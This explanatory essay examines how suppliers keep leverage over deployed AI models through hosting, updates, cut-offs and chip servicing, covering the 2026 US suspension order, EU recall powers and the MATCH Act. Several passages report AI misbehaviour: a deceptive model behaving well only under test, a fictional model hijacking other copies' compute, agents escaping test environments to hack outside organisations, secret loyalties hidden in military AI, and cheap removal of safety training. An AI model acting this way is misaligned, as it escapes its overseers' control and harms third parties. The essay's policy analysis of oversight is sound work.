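# Updates, access and maintenance as levers over deployed AI systems

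## What a supplier still does after an AI system is deployed

Most AI systems still depend on their makers after deployment. A customer may send each request to the maker's computers, wait for the maker's next version, or rely on a chip company for the software and spare parts that keep the customer's own machines running. A supplier is a company that makes or runs the model, chip or machine and continues to provide service for it after deployment. Service leverage is the influence a supplier has over a user because it can give, change or withhold that service.

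On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. This was a cut-off, which means withdrawing a service from a user, a country or everyone. It took effect the same day because the models ran on machines that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic could not have switched the models off if customers had held their own copies.

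### Weights and who holds them

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Its developer trains it using a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further so that the model answers usefully and refuses certain requests. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, called accelerators, and combines them with the user's request in a very long series of multiplications. Weights do not wear out, and an ordinary weights file has no expiry date and works without a connection to the developer. Anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run the model for as long as the chips last.

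A hospital might use a model to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters, paying for a hosted service in the first year, then downloading the same model's weights and running them on its own servers in the second. Some models allow both. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on the day it announced the model in July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

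Running a large model is harder than downloading it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, and few hospitals have that many, so a small hospital would probably have to use a smaller model. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid built on such a model for clinics with few resources. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further for a particular use) and compressed the result from 6.18 gigabytes to 1.93. An installation script downloads the weights once, and the tool can then run even if the machine never goes online again.

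The hospital's discharge letters might read the same in both years, but the two years differ in who can read the hospital's requests, alter the model or turn it off.

### Four arrangements, from most dependent to least

A hosted model runs on the machines of its supplier or the supplier's cloud partner, and users reach it over a network. Because every request passes through those machines, the supplier has a wide range of controls. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts them into five groups: a supplier can restrict particular users, limit how often anyone may call the model, filter answers or remove features, forbid certain uses, and shut the model down. The milder controls let a supplier deal with a problem without closing the service to people who badly need it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company caps hourly requests for everyone except a pre-approved list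 of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

The supplier of a hosted model can also review past use. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. For the hospital in its first year, a rule like this could leave patient details on another company's disks for a month. If the supplier tightens a filter overnight, the filter may block a doctor's question about opioid doses the next morning.

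When a customer uses a model through a cloud account, the cloud firm and the model's maker share these powers. The hospital calls the model from an account it rents from the cloud firm, and that firm, rather than the maker, runs the weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers many companies' models this way through a service called Bedrock. The makers cannot enter the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

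What the maker can learn about use then depends on the terms, which change. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* listed a setting that allowed Bedrock to share customers' data with model makers, and certain models required it. Under the November version, Bedrock does not share this data. AWS keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 and its two successors for up to 30 days and may have people review them. The maker receives none of this material, but it made human review a condition of access to those models, so a customer that refuses review and has no exemption cannot use them.

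Stopping a model in a cloud account also takes two steps, a request from the maker and action by the host. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. About four hours later, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. The outage tracker Pingoru preserved the notice as *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

A customer could easily mistake one of these arrangements for the other. AWS, for example, sells Claude in two ways. According to AWS's *Claude Platform*, Anthropic operates one and processes the customer's data outside AWS, while on the other, Bedrock, AWS processes the data and does not pass it on. Both can appear on the same AWS bill.

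In a closed-network deployment, the supplier hands over a copy of the model to run inside the customer's isolated system. Claude Gov is Anthropic's set of models for national security users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed Claude Gov model or view the customer's prompts. The supplier's usage rules still bind the customer, but only by contract. If the supplier wants the model to behave differently, it has to deliver a new one and rely on the customer to install it.

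An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the supplier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after the download, the developer has no central point from which to observe use and no way to retract the model. Developers can still find indirect signs of use by watching how people abuse comparable hosted models, on the assumption that similar abuse happens out of sight, and by examining the modified versions that users publish, but they can't learn from these signs what a particular hospital is doing.

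A supplier keeps more control over the safeguards of a closed model than over those of an open-weight one. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Attackers have also stripped protections from a closed model through its supplier's fine-tuning service, but Toh and Jain note that the supplier can detect such an attack and revoke the result. The host of a closed model can also push a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone adopt one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

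A supplier has about as little technical control over a copy in a closed network as over a downloaded one, but its commercial and legal position is stronger. It has a contract with a customer it can identify, and that customer usually wants the next version, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may not know that a hospital is using it.

### The services that continue

A supplier's most obvious continuing service is access, but it also supplies new versions, a service users tend to underrate. Suppliers retire old models to free capacity for new ones. *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before Anthropic retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. On 23 November 2026, for example, Anthropic told customers using Claude Opus 4.5 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. AWS sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock.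 For those launched there since September 2026, its *Model lifecycle* generally gives six months' notice, but sometimes only 45 days. During the notice period, customers cannot start new fine-tuning on the old model, and AWS does not move them to a replacement automatically.

So under its first-year arrangement, the hospital will eventually lose its model even if nobody wishes it harm, and each time it will have to test the successor on its own records. Under its second-year arrangement, it can keep one version indefinitely. It can also roll back a faulty update itself by restoring the earlier version, if somebody saved the file.

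A supplier may also provide safeguard classifiers, monitoring and fine-tuning. Safeguard classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. Because they run beside the model, the supplier can adjust them without retraining it. In monitoring, the supplier looks for patterns across many requests, such as one account probing for weaknesses over several weeks. Fine-tuning adapts the model to the customer's work, and the supplier may do it for the customer or only provide the tools. A hospital that runs its own copy of the model has to find people to do this work or go without these services.

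The remaining services concern hardware. Drivers are the programs through which a computer's operating system controls its chips, and firmware is software stored on the chips and circuit boards. Chipmakers update both to fix faults, close security holes and support new kinds of model. Spare parts include fans, power supplies, memory, network cards and accelerators. On-site engineers matter most for large computing clusters and for the machines that manufacture chips, where fixing a fault may require someone who knows that particular equipment. With a hosted model, the host handles all of this. If the hospital downloads the weights instead, it no longer depends on the model's maker, but it has to deal directly with the company that made its chips.

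| Service | Hosted model | Customer's cloud account | Closed network | Open-weight model | User feels the loss within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (seeing use) | Supplier can see use | Cloud firm can; the maker only if the terms allow | Supplier cannot | Supplier cannot | Weeks or longer, as abuse goes unnoticed |
| Safeguard classifiers (changing behaviour) | Supplier can adjust them at any time | Cloud firm can, or the maker through it | Customer must install any change | User may ignore or remove them | Days to months, as new jailbreaks spread |
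| New versions and fine-tuning (changing behaviour) | Supplier can replace the model | Maker supplies, cloud firm schedules | Supplier can only offer | Supplier can only publish | Months |
| Access (stopping operation) | Supplier can stop it | Cloud firm can; the maker by asking it | Supplier cannot | Supplier cannot | Minutes |
| Engineers on site | Host's concern | Cloud firm's concern | Customer needs them | User needs them, if the installation is large | Weeks to months |
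| Drivers and firmware | Host's concern | Cloud firm's concern | Chipmaker can withhold updates | Chipmaker can withhold updates | Months to years |
| Spare parts | Host's concern | Cloud firm's concern | Chipmaker can withhold them | Chipmaker can withhold them | Years, if the user has spares |

Only the figure for access is based on a recorded event. In June, several hours passed between the government's order and the notice on AWS, but once a host revokes access, the user finds out with the next request. The other timings are rough orders of magnitude, and those for hardware depend on how often chips fail. They also assume that the equipment works on the day the service ends, whereas a hospital whose only server has just broken down would be affected by the lack of spare parts that same day.

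### Denial and coercion

Cutting off a user can serve two purposes, denial and coercion. Denial means withdrawing service to reduce what the user can do, whatever the user then decides. Coercion means withdrawing service, or threatening to, in order to make the user change its conduct. It would be denial if a government barred suppliers from serving the hospital's country because it did not want institutions there to have the model, and the hospital could not regain access by changing its conduct. It would be coercion if the supplier told the hospital that access would end on Friday unless a doctor checked every discharge letter before it went out. Coercion works best when the user complies and the supplier never has to withdraw service.

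For customers, the June suspension looked like denial. The government used an export control, a rule requiring a licence before goods, software, technology or services go to foreign users. It set no condition that a customer, such as a hospital, could meet to regain access to Fable 5. Everyday service terms, by contrast, allow coercion on a small scale. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated checks look for breaches of the rules, and AWS may then ask the customer for an explanation. It may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or does not reply.

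Cutting off service to deny a user the system works best without warning, because notice gives the user time to find a replacement. Coercing the user requires a warning, a demand the user can understand, and a service that will still be worth having afterwards. If the supplier cuts service first and states its terms later, the user may already have found a replacement.

Suppliers can also deny capability gradually. Nobody can take the downloaded model away from the hospital in its second year, but the model's maker can stop publishing newer versions, and the chipmaker can refuse updates and parts. The hospital then keeps what it has while its machines age and others adopt better systems. Whether this succeeds depends on whether the aim was to remove a capability the hospital already had or to stop it from gaining a better one.

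### When dependence becomes leverage

A supplier can have little leverage even over a user that depends heavily on it. Its leverage depends first on how much harm losing the model would do. If the hospital uses the model only to write letters, its doctors can go back to typing them. The supplier's threat to withdraw the model is much stronger if the hospital has built it into emergency triage, where an outage could injure patients. O'Brien and colleagues expect users to become dependent on newly deployed capabilities, and they advise companies to work out fallback options with them in advance. This is sound advice for patient safety, but it also weakens the supplier's threat.

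A supplier's leverage also depends on the user being unable to find a substitute in time. During the June suspension, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a hospital with simple needs might have switched to one of them the same evening and tested it carefully later. Larger users need longer. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, when the US Department of War decided in February 2026 to drop Anthropic, it required the company to keep serving it for up to six months while it moved to another supplier. The time needed depends on the user and the service, and includes any approvals the user must obtain.

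The supplier must also be able to bear its own losses. If it cuts off access, it loses revenue and reputation and may be sued. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model for safety reasons may also lose ground to rivals that do not. Even much milder measures can hurt a supplier's business. Anthropic wrote that its 30-day data rule "carries real costs for us with customers". A government that orders a cut-off avoids most of these losses. In June, the supplier had to apologise to customers for a decision the government had made. Such orders are therefore easier to give than the supplier's own finances would suggest.

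Coercion, unlike denial, also requires the user to believe that complying will keep or restore the service. Suppose the hospital agrees to have a doctor check every letter, and the supplier then adds a second demand, or a government stops the service anyway for its own reasons. The hospital learns that complying does not secure the service, so the next time it is threatened, it would be sensible to spend the money on a server room instead.

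## Is the supplier's continuing access a safeguard or a threat?

A hospital that moves its model onto its own servers no longer has to fear that the model's maker will cut it off. But if researchers later find that the model gives dangerous advice, nobody outside the hospital can withdraw it. Some people who work on AI policy think this is a bad trade, because some of a model's dangers surface only after release and someone must stay able to restrict, correct or withdraw it. Others reply that whoever can correct a system can also disable it or change it to serve their own purposes, a fear the Pentagon has voiced about Anthropic.

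### Lending the tool and keeping the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a paper from Oxford, makes an early case for developers keeping control of their models. It points out that a model's weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use. Publishing the weights gives away both, but a developer who hosts the model can let people use it in limited ways without handing over the information. Shevlane calls this structured access.

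Limiting how an AI system is used requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building their own version. A developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medicine from the training data, which would damage the model for everyone, or it could vet customers and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Vetting works only if customers cannot get the model another way.

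Shevlane doubts that a developer can publish most of a system and hold back only the dangerous part, because a user who knows enough to use the system for good generally knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers tried something similar in 2019 with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive output.

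The most important point in Shevlane's case is that a release is permanent. Developers are bad at forecasting what people will do with a new technology, but a host can still remove a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane considers building similar limits into copies that run on users' own machines, but calls that "an uphill struggle".

### Correcting a model after release

O'Brien and colleagues turn the principle into a procedure. They argue that testing before release will miss some dangers because the tests are immature and can't cover every possible use. Some failures appear only when a model interacts with other software or attackers outside testing. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

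Models also become more capable after release, as people find new ways to use them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company tests a model and later, without changing it, raises the hourly limit on customers' requests. Programs that let the model work through long tasks by itself had been stalling a few minutes into every hour. With the higher limit they run without stopping, and someone uses them to destabilise the government of a small country.

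The measures they propose range from blocking one user to shutting the model down, with many steps in between. A supplier can shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), cut the model off from the web, or stop it from setting its own goals. Shutdown also has degrees. The supplier can pull the model from the market, cut power to the servers, destroy the model and its data, or promise not to bring it back until independent reviewers agree.

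O'Brien and colleagues borrow the procedure for using these measures from cybersecurity. It has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The company lists the threats it expects and decides what evidence would trigger action. It names the people who may act, and agrees fallback systems with customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff and software watch how people use the model, retest it, and separate real incidents from false alarms.
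3. **Execution.** The company alerts the authorities and contains the damage, for example by closing an account. Then it works on the cause, which may mean retraining the model.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The repaired model returns only after extensive tests, preferably with outsiders involved, and the company works out why it missed the problem.

Another of their scenarios shows the speed they have in mind. At one in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. One copy, told to develop an antiviral drug, has been hijacking requests meant for other copies to use their computing power. Customers mark so many answers as unsatisfactory that an automatic 3% limit suspends service for all but a few essential users. By five, the security team has worked out that something has tampered with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the team shuts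 the model down completely.

This example is fictional, and a real incident would probably run less smoothly. The paper describes what could go wrong. Monitoring produces more data than analysts can read, and after too many false alarms they start to ignore alarms. A patient attacker can spread suspicious requests over a long period so that nobody connects them. Automated systems can also fail faster than people can respond, as in 2012, when faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. And a company that expects to lose customers by withdrawing a model has a reason to set the threshold for withdrawal too high.

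The most serious obstacle is that none of this works once the supplier has lost control of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" on them. They therefore advise developers to keep control over access, and policymakers to explore whether they could require this control for high-risk models.

As evidence that dangers surface late, the paper cites two chatbots that their makers withdrew soon after launch. Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. These cases show that testing misses problems, but the harm was mostly embarrassment, and hardly anyone had come to depend on either system. A more serious example is the jailbreak that preceded the June 2026 suspension. Amazon's researchers found it after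 Fable 5 was already on sale.

### The EU's power to recall a model

The European Union has written this view into its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the supplier of a "high-risk" system, such as software for emergency triage in hospitals, to act immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. The supplier must bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. The duty takes effect in December 2027 for triage software and most other stand-alone uses, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

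A separate power covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a supplier to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. In EU product law, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while recall applies to products that customers already have. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the strength of this power depends on where the model runs.

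The wording gives the Commission considerable discretion. It may demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such test of its own, only the general condition that a request be "necessary and appropriate". Suppliers get some protection because the Commission's AI Office may first open a dialogue with them, and the Commission can make commitments they offer there binding and close the matter. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives model suppliers the procedural rights in EU market-surveillance law, which include a chance to be heard.

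The Commission has held its enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026 and has not yet asked anyone to withdraw one. Its first case concerns two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the investigation in October. The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). As of 6 December it was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). It could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

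The case is an awkward first test of recall. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, so lawyers disagree about whether it applies. The incidents support the claim that models can do harm their makers did not foresee. But the harm came from inside the companies, so taking a product off the market would not have prevented it.

### The same switch in other hands

On 15 June 2026, three days after the US order to Anthropic, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published the opposing case. *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the suspension as the arrival of the "kill switch", meaning the remote suspension of a digital service. In the Council's view, European organisations were about to build AI into their daily work, and a foreign government had just shown that it could stop two of the most advanced models without warning.

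The Council cites two precedents. It says that in October 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela to comply with an order from President Trump, and that users there could no longer even open PDF documents. Adobe obtained a US licence at the end of that month to continue serving the country. The second precedent involves Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has been under US sanctions since 2025 and, according to the Council, no longer has access to American digital services.

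In both cases the supplier's government made the decision, so a good relationship with the supplier would not have protected the customer. The judge's case is more troubling for anyone who sees service leverage as a safety tool, because the target was a court official and nobody had found a fault in the software. Still, both suppliers only withdrew service. Neither case shows a supplier secretly altering a product to serve its own or its government's ends, which would be worse and much harder to notice. The Council itself thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office software and cloud hosting is unlikely.

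The Council notes that keeping data and computing on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop American services from being cut off. If an American company runs the hospital's model in a data centre near Paris, the hospital's requests could still fail on the day of a US order.

The Council also doubts the premise of the safeguard view. It describes talk of catastrophic risk as a strategy of large technology companies, which can use the alleged danger to justify keeping the best models, and the income from them, to themselves. It adds that closing models makes independent audits harder. The companies do have that incentive, but it has no bearing on whether the dangers are real. The Council was writing before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organisations, and those disclosures make it harder to call the danger "alleged".

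### Grading clouds by who can stop them

Nine days before the suspension, the European Commission had proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a law that would reduce Europe's exposure to cut-offs. Its explanatory memorandum reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. The share held by EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The memorandum warns that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision". GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, a newsletter from a transatlantic think tank, describes the aim as ensuring that no supplier has a kill switch for sensitive public work. It compares the approach to the one Western governments took towards the Chinese company Huawei, now applied to the United States.

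The proposal would grade cloud services for the public sector at four levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises them:

| Level | What the cloud service must offer | What it would mean for a cut-off ordered abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure located in the EU | A foreign owner could still have to obey the order |
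| 2 | Demonstrated independence from third countries | Depends on how strictly auditors test the independence |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and personnel | The order would have to work through foreign parts or software |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no third-country interference | The order should have no effect on the service |

The right-hand column is an inference from the summary, not part of the proposal. National governments would assess which level each of their activities needs, so a public hospital might need a higher level for emergency triage than for its canteen menus.

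Even level 4 would not fully protect customers, because the levels grade clouds and a customer also needs a model. A fully European cloud can run open-weight or European models, but it can run a closed American model only if the maker agrees to supply it, and an American export control could forbid that. Customers who want the best closed models may therefore have to accept that a foreign company or government could cut off their access, whatever cloud they choose.

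*Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliament Research, 2026) reports that the law was also still a proposal in mid-November. Several EU organisations supported it, and complaints that it was discriminatory came mostly from outside the EU, according to the same report. Some critics think it is too weak. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to preserve the status quo more than change it. They object, among other things, that it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a matter of information security.

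### When AI does the work of the state

The Council worries about foreigners, whereas Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry about a country's own leaders and AI companies. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, and coups have failed because too many of them refused. If AI systems can do that work, a small group could seize power without anyone else's consent.

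"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass every security test and then serve the plotters. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking until nobody could resist.

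A supplier that continues to serve the state's AI could make the last two easier. It delivers the new versions, and someone could hide a secret loyalty in one of them. It may also be able to stop the systems that a parliament or court relies on while leaving the plotters' systems running. The argument is a forecast about systems capable enough to replace soldiers and officials, and we have no past case to check it against. But the harm would be very hard to reverse, so even a small probability would justify precautions.

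The same argument is also a reason to keep suppliers involved. If a president wants an AI workforce with no scruples, a supplier that can see what the systems are doing and refuse to continue is one of the few remaining obstacles. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, wider sharing of the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical functions from several independent companies. They do not propose removing the suppliers' controls.

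### How each side answers the other

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access would concentrate power in AI companies, and replied that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules for access. He also questioned whether publishing a model spreads power at all. A hospital that downloads a model can use it as it likes, but has no say over how an insurer uses the same model against the hospital's patients. People would need some collective control over the technology to have that say, and such control becomes much harder once everyone has a copy.

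Making a tool widely available does not always help the weak most. Shevlane gives the example of handcuffs, which mainly help the police no matter how many people own a pair. Similarly, employers can use AI surveillance on their staff, who can't use it on them. A supplier that controls access could at least refuse to serve a government that wanted AI for political repression.

The June suspension is a difficult case for part of this reply. A government did set the rules for access, as Shevlane had suggested one might, but that was the problem for a French hospital, whose patients have no vote in the United States. Public control makes the power to cut off access more legitimate only for people who have some influence over the public body that holds it.

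Defenders of the switch can answer that this is a reason to constrain it. The EU procedure allows dialogue and gives suppliers a right to be heard, and a similar process might have prevented a hasty order in June. This answer is good within one legal system but does little for users abroad, because the EU can't require the US government to follow European procedure, and European courts can't restore an American service that American law forbids.

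Sharing the power among several parties is another possible answer, but how they share it matters. O'Brien and colleagues leave open who should hold the authority, though they mention Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to halt work. Suppose three parties can each stop a model, and their errors are independent. Each would miss 20% of real emergencies and stop the model in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong.

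| Who must agree to a stop | Emergencies missed | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | 14% |
| Any two | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three | 49% | 0.01% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real conflict. Someone who mainly fears a dangerous model will want any one party to be able to shut the system down, while someone who mainly fears a political shutdown will want all of them to have to agree. The calculation also assumes that the three parties' errors are independent, which fails if one government can give orders to all of them. An American model maker, its American cloud partner and an American regulator would therefore give a European hospital much less protection than the table suggests.

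Opponents of the supplier's off switch have to explain who else would stop a dangerous model, and their best answer is the user. A hospital with its own copy can turn the model off, and will want to if it is hurting patients. This works for accidents if the hospital hears about the fault, but a user who intends harm won't stop the model, and such users are the main reason to keep control elsewhere. The case for the switch as a safeguard is therefore strongest where the user is the likely wrongdoer, and weakest where the supplier or its government is.

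### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is over the factual question of when serious dangers show up. If they usually show up before release, or only after someone has copied the weights, the supplier's power to withdraw a model prevents little harm. Two embarrassing chatbots and one jailbreak are too few cases to establish how often dangers show up after release but before the weights are copied, when the supplier can still act.

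The answer also depends on whether suppliers have any control over the users who could do the most damage, such as armed forces that run models in closed networks. If they have none, access is both a weaker safeguard and a smaller threat than the two sides suppose. Updates are a separate problem, because a customer who installs a new version may have no good way to tell whether it fixes the model or sabotages it. For hardware, the supplier's leverage depends on how long chips and the machines that make them keep working without their makers' support.

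The two sides also disagree about how precisely a cut-off would be targeted. Defenders picture a supplier stopping one abuser while emergency services keep their access, and critics expect an order that stops everyone. Finally, a cut-off can affect users who see it happen to somebody else. If most of them stay, the supplier can use the switch again when it finds a real danger. If they leave for models they can download and keep, each cut-off reduces the number of systems the supplier can still switch off.

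## Should rivals be cut off from service or kept dependent on it?

Chinese factories make their most advanced chips partly on machines made and still maintained by ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one. Many members of the US Congress want the maintenance to stop so that China makes fewer chips for AI. By contrast, Jensen Huang, who runs the American chip designer Nvidia, thinks the United States should keep selling chips to China, within limits, because customers who rely on American technology leave a smaller market for Chinese rivals.

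### A sales ban leaves the old machines running

The installed base is the stock of machines already sold and in use. China's includes hundreds of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), a briefing that supports a bill now before Congress. These machines print circuit patterns on silicon by shining ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water, which makes the patterns finer. If the Netherlands stopped selling them, China would still have the ones it has already bought.

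A service ban would affect those machines too. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate tools and replace parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The US government already bars three American toolmakers (KLA, Lam and Applied Materials) from doing this work at Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments still allow it, even on tools that their companies are no longer allowed to sell there. Supporters of the bill think this is unfair to American companies as well as dangerous.

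Chipmaking tools matter in this debate because AI developers need so much computing power. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, says that the largest data centre using Chinese-made chips reportedly holds only 9,000 of them, about 1% of the size of the largest American one. Chinese developers have to spend more to get similar results from many weaker chips. FDD considers advanced chipmaking technology the last major obstacle for China's AI industry, so it wants Washington to keep that technology hard for China to obtain.

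In Congress, both parties make this case. At a hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said the United States must win the race to control machine intelligence. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, warned against letting the Chinese military use American AI technology against Americans. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records both speeches. The House Select Committee on China and the Foreign Affairs Committee are investigating whether Nvidia's safeguards have let restricted chips reach China.

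### What the MATCH Act would do

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill with bipartisan sponsors in both chambers, defines servicing broadly. As introduced in April, the Senate bill uses the term to cover both in-person and remote work, including repairs, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on adjusting the manufacturing process. ASML would not be able to get around the law by sending a software fix remotely instead of sending engineers.

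The restrictions would apply to both equipment and customers. For equipment, US officials would list the tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make at comparable quality and in enough volume to meet 75% of their demand. ASML's immersion machines would be listed automatically. Companies would need a licence to sell or service a listed tool anywhere in those countries, and officials would refuse it as a matter of policy. Existing foreign-owned factories there would be exempt.

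The bill would deny foreign equipment and service to all facilities of the Chinese companies SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, describes this as cutting off "all foreign exports, servicing, and technical support". The same would apply to any other Chinese company that makes advanced chips or the tools for making them. The sponsors want toolmakers covered because China would need them to escape the controls.

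Congress has no direct authority over Dutch engineers, so the bill starts with diplomacy. The State and Commerce Departments would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. They could extend this once, by up to 90 days, for an ally already taking steps they can verify. An ally could therefore delay for at most about eight months.

After that, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Under the Senate text, the rule could apply to a tool with even a small amount of American content. If ASML ignored the controls, ChinaTalk explains, the US government could in theory fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Commerce could lift its controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones.

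The bill uses denial against China and coercion against America's allies. China could do nothing to get the service back, whereas the Netherlands and Japan would face a clear demand with a deadline and could end the pressure by complying.

### The bill in December 2026

The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December, but it was close. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, less than three weeks after its introduction, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By July, senators had added it and two other chip bills to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one has a good chance of becoming law. Beijing called the move a threat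 to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

On 3 December Scott agreed to attach all three bills, giving the sponsors the last approval they needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). But five days later, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

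Negotiators had also weakened the servicing provision. Faisal reports that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would no longer face an outright ban. Officials could still deny China the service by refusing every licence, but if they decided case by case, they could also grant it on conditions or withhold it during a dispute. That would let a president use the law for bargaining as well as denial.

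Some supporters of a cutoff want to bar the president from lifting it. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in this, because Chinese negotiators could not then demand chipmaking tools in return for something else. American negotiators could truthfully say they had no power to grant them. But the president also could not offer to restore service in exchange for better conduct.

### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government says it should decide what Dutch companies export to China. Prime Minister Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

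This objection is about who decides, so it would apply even if the Dutch government itself wanted to end the servicing. The French AI and Digital Council made a similar complaint about the June suspension of Anthropic's models, but there the US government was giving orders to an American company. Under the MATCH Act, it would be telling a Dutch company what its engineers may do in China.

The Netherlands also has money at stake. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, from both new machines and service. The bill would leave some of that business legal, since Chinese factories outside the restricted group could still buy the kinds of equipment that China itself makes well. But ASML would face the strongest Chinese competition for those products.

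Allies have resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts this would happen again, because negotiations over chip tools have gone on for years and the Dutch and Japanese already accept some American enforcement against smuggling. It adds that European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while chip tools matter mainly to a few companies.

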